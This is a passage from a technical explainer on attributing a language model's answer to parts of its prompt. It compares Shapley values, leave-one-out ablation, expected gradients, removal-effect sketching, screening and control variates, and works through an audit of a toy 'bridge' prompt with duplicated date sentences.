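The functions f and g both have Shapley values of 1.33 for each date sentence and 1.2 for D. Deleting A from the full prompt lowers g by 1.33 but leaves f unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the Shapley values, even exact ones, which function describes the model.

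The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail in this way, not that they fail on every model or for every question. It does not rule out methods designed for a stated task. The argument needs two models with the same scores but different answers to the question, and no such pair exists if the score is itself the answer. For example, A's leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting A, which is 0 under f and 1.33 under g. Neither leave-one-out scores nor ContextCite's weights are complete, and ContextCite's weights are designed to predict the results of random ablations.

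This exemption covers only the stated task. The surrogate weights (1, 1, 1, 1.2) fit both f and an additive function with those coefficients, so a user can't work out from them what deleting A alone would do. A method can also perform a clear task badly, as an attribution head does when two sentences with different effects have the same features. Bilodeau and colleagues stress defining the task, because running the model repeatedly on that task can then work better than a complex attribution method. For example, two forward passes are enough to measure the effect of deleting A.

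### Which question each test answers

If two methods estimate the same quantity, we can tell which is right by comparing both with exact values on short prompts. Otherwise, we first have to decide which question we want to answer. The last column shows which scores would do best on the bridge answer.

| Test | Question it answers | Best scores for "12 May" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k drop | Which k sources lower the answer's probability most when deleted together? | D first for k = 1; A, B and C first for k = 3 |
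| LDS | Which scores put the effects of random deletions in the right order? | D between two and three times as high as each date sentence |
| π-Soft-NS | Which words preserve the output when few remain? | one date sentence, if one sentence in four stays |
| π-Soft-NC | Which words change the output most when a fixed share disappears? | D for one sentence in four; A, B and C for three in four |
| Counterfactual edits | What must change to produce a particular alternative answer? | A, B and C for "14 May"; D for "May 12" |
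| Hidden message | Does the method find the text that states a planted fact? | A, B and C |
| Conversation graphs | Does the method find the turns that annotators trace a claim to? | A, B and C |
| Answer accuracy | Which passages are enough for a correct answer, and necessary for one? | A, B and C as a group |

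## Can the methods be combined?

Gradients take little compute but capture only local effects, while ablations measure the effects of actual removals and take more compute. Researchers have combined the two by computing gradients at random points, by adding estimates of higher derivatives to the gradient, and by using quickly computed scores to choose which ablations to run or to reduce noise in their results.

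### Expected gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over evenly spaced points between one baseline and the input. Expected gradients uses random points instead, and usually draws the baseline x′ at random too:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Captum's implementation of GradientSHAP also adds a little random noise to the input. Arora and colleagues use a version of expected gradients with a fixed counterfactual prompt as the baseline, so only the position on the path is random. The expected value of this version equals the integrated gradients attribution.

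For the bridge prompt with an empty baseline, one random point α gives sentence A a score of 4(1 − α)². The score averages 4/3, with a standard deviation of about 1.19.

| Gradients computed | Error in A's score, evenly spaced points | Typical error, random points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.37 | 0.53 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| 300 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

Evenly spaced points are more accurate at every budget in the table. Random points have the advantage that their error averages to zero over repeated runs, while the error from evenly spaced points is the same in every run. The scores from random points add up to 5.2 only on average.

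Random draws become more useful when several baselines seem equally reasonable. Fifty baselines with 20 steps each would take 1,000 gradients, while 200 random draws can cover all fifty. But the scores depend on how often each baseline is drawn, so the user still has to choose a distribution over baselines. If half the draws use the empty context and half use the half-strength baseline, A scores 0.75 and D scores 0.9. A outranks D only if the empty context makes up more than about 76% of the draws.

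### Sketching the effect of removal

Liaw and colleagues' algorithm estimates leave-one-out effects from derivatives at the full prompt. Each source i has a weight w_i that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). In every attention layer, the algorithm multiplies the source's exponentiated attention scores by 1 − w_i before normalising. At w_i = 1, no other token can attend to the source, which is the same as deleting it while leaving the other tokens at their original positions.

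Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the fixed response, and let e_i be the vector that removes only source i. The Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \partial_i \phi + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \partial_i^2 \phi + \tfrac{1}{6}\, \partial_i^3 \phi + \dots$$

One backward pass gives the exact first-order term for every source. Higher-order terms are harder to compute, because a prompt with 1,000 sources has a million second derivatives and a billion third derivatives.

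We can use random directions to estimate the terms we need without computing all the others. Suppose the second-degree part of φ is −0.5w_A² + 0.6w_A w_D, so that removing A alone contributes −0.5. Let g_A and g_D each be +1 or −1 at random. The derivative of this part with respect to w_A, evaluated at g, is −g_A + 0.6g_D. Multiplying it by g_A/2 gives −0.5 + 0.3g_A g_D, which is −0.2 or −0.8 with equal probability. The average is the correct −0.5 because the interaction with D cancels out. The same model call also gives an estimate for every other source.

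The real algorithm uses random complex numbers, which make the unwanted terms cancel at higher degrees too:

1. Compute φ(0) and all first derivatives with one forward and one backward pass.
2. Draw m random directions. For each one, differentiate the backward pass itself along that direction, which gives an estimate for every source at every degree up to N.
3. For each source and degree, discard the most extreme estimates and average the rest.
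4. Use the same data to find the K sources with the noisiest estimates, and measure their effects by actually removing them one at a time.
5. For all other sources, add up the terms of the expansion.

### Why the number of calls does not depend on prompt length

The error guarantee requires φ to be stable, meaning that its higher-degree coefficients shrink fast enough. Let T^(r) be the array of degree-r coefficients, and let its norm be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Stability requires

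$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1, with α(B) independent of prompt length. For a fixed probability of failure, the algorithm then estimates all leave-one-out values to within ε · α(4), using a number of model calls of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of calls does not depend on prompt length because the total noise across sources is bounded. Each source's noise depends on its own slice of the coefficient arrays, and the squared norms of an array's slices add up to the squared norm of the whole array, which stability bounds. If the total variance is at most 1, for example, no more than ten sources can have a variance above 0.1, whether the prompt has 100 sources or 100,000. The algorithm removes the noisiest sources directly, and the others need few random directions. By contrast, adapting an earlier sketching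 method for training data would take on the order of log(n)/ε² calls for n sources.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When n is large enough, any algorithm that uses only the values, gradients and directional derivatives of φ needs at least this order of calls. The proof uses functions of the form φ(w) = wᵀAw with a random matrix A, whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of A. Each call gives only the products of A with two vectors, so a few calls can't determine the whole diagonal. The bound does not apply to algorithms that also use the model's internal computation.

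These bounds leave out constant factors, which are large in the proof. With ε = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 114,000 calls, so removing every source separately would take fewer calls for any prompt with fewer sources than that. Such constants are often much larger than a method needs in practice, but each call also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass.

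Copies make the guarantee weaker. If partial removal follows the multilinear extension, the expansion for the bridge prompt is

$$\phi(w) = 5.2 - 1.2\, w_D - 4\, w_A w_B w_C$$

The last term makes α(4) at least 105, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.001. The same term is zero for any single removal, so even a perfect run would give A, B and C an effect of zero.

### One prompt on Llama-3.2-1B

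Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a single prompt with 12 short passages. The question was what colour a heated coating turns, and only the seventh passage contained the answer. They kept the model's response fixed and scored whole passages instead of tokens. The seventh passage had the largest gradient, so they removed it to measure its effect exactly, then kept it in the prompt while sketching the other eleven. They ran 128 trials with eight random directions each and used terms up to the fourth degree.

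The estimated norms of the coefficient arrays fell from each degree to the next, as expected under stability. The new estimates also varied less than those of the older sketching method when both used the same number of directions. For the four plotted passages, the algorithm's estimate of its own noise stayed above the variation between trials.

The researchers call these experiments "extremely minimal" and point out that removing all 12 passages one at a time may be faster. Results for four degrees can't establish a condition that must hold for every degree, and the function they sketched did not include the most influential passage. The prompt also contained no second copy of the answer. It is still unknown whether φ is stable for larger models and for prompts with thousands of sources, where the method would save the most.

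### Screening with a cheap score

Screening selects a few sources with a score that takes little compute, then measures their effects by ablation. On the bridge prompt, the local gradient of the multilinear extension is (0, 0, 0, 1.2). A screen that keeps only sources with a nonzero gradient discards A, B and C. Removing D then confirms an effect of 1.2, and an auditor might conclude that D is the only sentence that matters. Keeping the top two or three sources would not help, because at least one date sentence would remain in the prompt while the auditor tested the others.

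We can detect this mistake with one more forward pass. If we remove all the discarded sources together, f falls from 5.2 to 1.2, so they must have contained something important. In a real model, copies may have nonzero gradients through their value vectors, but the check takes little enough compute to run anyway.

Liu and colleagues ran the best test of screening on language models, using leave-one-out scores from a smaller model as the screen. When they kept half of the sources, the screen retained about 90% of those with exceptionally large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model. By their formula, screening 100 sources with an 8-billion-parameter model and rescoring the top ten with the large model is about 8 times faster than exact leave-one-out, compared with about 9 times for the small model alone, so rescoring adds little time. However, the test counts a source as important only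 if removing it alone has a large effect, so it can't measure how often the screen discards sources that duplicate each other.

The evidence for gradient screening is the single prompt above, where the gradient picked out the only passage with the answer. No published study appears to have tested AT2 as a screen for later ablations.

### Control variates

A cheap predictor can also reduce the noise in a sampled score. One applies the predictor to the same random orders or subsets as the language model, then compares its average over the sample with its exact average. If the sample happened to make the predictor's average too high, it probably distorted the model's average in a related way. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, write the correction as

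$$\tilde{A} = \hat{A} - c\,(\hat{B} - B^*)$$

where Â is the sampled score, B̂ is the predictor's average over the same sample, and B* is its exact average. With the best choice of c, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between Â and B̂. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, so 36 samples give the same precision as 100 without the correction.

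For the bridge prompt, a simple predictor of A's contribution is the number of other date sentences that come before it in the random order. Its exact average is 1, and the best c is −2. In the earlier unlucky run, A came first among the date sentences in 28 of 100 orders and scored 1.12. If A came second in 36 orders and third in 36, the predictor's average was 1.08. The corrected score is then 1.12 + 2 × 0.08 = 1.28, which correctly puts A above D. The predictor's correlation with A's contribution is −0.87, so the correction leaves a quarter of the variance, and about 190 orders would be enough instead of the earlier 770.

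A good predictor is harder to find for a real prompt. The local gradient predicts the same contribution for A in every order, so it cannot correct for differences between orders. In the bridge example, adding the second derivatives at the full prompt would not help, since they are all zero. AT2 also gives each sentence a fixed score, so subtracting its predictions before an ordinary linear regression and adding its scores back afterwards would not change the result. In ContextCite's penalised regression, the same steps would pull the weights towards AT2's scores instead of towards zero. This might help when there are few ablations, but there seems to be no published test of it.

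A smaller language model could capture the effect of copies, but using it as a control variate would require its exact average score, which also takes a lot of compute to calculate. The correlation of 0.94 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models doesn't show how well this would work, because it compares scores across different sentences, while a control variate depends on how one sentence's contribution varies between random orders.

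The published tests mostly use tabular data. Goldwasser and Hooker built their predictor from a Taylor expansion of the model and tested it on five datasets, with about 10 to 20 features on average. For neural networks, the correction reduced variance by 0 to 92%, depending on the dataset and how they filled in missing features. On German credit data, it reduced their measure of ranking changes between runs from about 60 to 20. They suspect that the results were weaker for some neural networks because steep gradients make a Taylor expansion less accurate. Language models could have the same problem.

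In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) learn the predictor from the samples. They fit a function, usually a set of decision trees, to some of the measured subsets and calculate its exact Shapley values. They use the remaining subsets to estimate and correct the difference between these values and the model's Shapley values. Fitting and correcting on separate subsets keeps the final estimate unbiased.

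On eight datasets, with 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's average squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. For datasets with 30 or more features, the tested models were random forests, which decision trees can approximate unusually well. With very few samples, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP. Forty evaluations per source would mean 3,920 forward passes for ContextCite's 98-sentence example, so the results with few samples may matter more for language models.

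*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) comes closest to a test on text. It uses a similar tree-based method on 54 datasets, including some language tasks, and reports the lowest error at both small and large budgets. It estimates interactions, which measure how much one source's effect depends on another. For A and B in the bridge prompt, the Banzhaf interaction is −2, which is negative because the two sentences can replace each other. It also finds that the correction does not always help, because its noise grows with the number of sources and exponentially with the number of sources in each interaction.

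### An audit of one answer

Suppose the bridge prompt has 40 sentences, made up of A, B, C, D and 36 about the weather that have no effect. We want to know what led the model to write "12 May". A trained AT2 module scores A at 2.5 and D at 1.2, but it scores B and C close to zero because the attention goes to the first copy of the date. The audit then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Forward passes | Result |
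|---|---|---|
| Measure f for the full and the empty context | 2 | 5.2 and 0 |
| Compute the AT2 scores | less than 1 | A and D lead |
| Remove A, then D, separately | 2 | f falls by 0 and by 1.2 |
| Remove A and D together | 1 | f falls by 1.2 |
| Keep only A and D | 1 | f stays at 5.2 |
| Remove A, keep D, and randomly remove about half of the other 38 sentences, 100 times | 100 | B and C stand out |
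| Remove A, B and C together, then each pair of them | 4 | f falls by 4 for all three, by 0 for each pair |

In the first 6 forward passes, A and D were enough to preserve the answer, but removing A changed nothing. Some of the other 38 sentences must therefore be able to replace A, even though AT2 gave them low scores.

We use the random ablations to find these sentences. Keeping A in the prompt would hide the effect of the other copies, so we remove it from every sample. B then changes f by 4 whenever C is also missing, which happens half the time. Its regression weight is therefore 2, twice what it would be if A were also kept or removed at random. With 100 ablations and 38 weights to estimate, the standard error is about 0.26, so the 95% intervals for B and C run from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. The intervals for the weather sentences are centered near zero and extend about 0.5 on each side.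 About two of these 36 intervals will exclude zero by chance, so we should test any such sentence again with new ablations.

The final group removals confirm that A, B and C can replace one another. The whole audit takes 110 forward passes, plus the computation of the AT2 scores. Exact leave-one-out would have taken 41 passes but identified only D.
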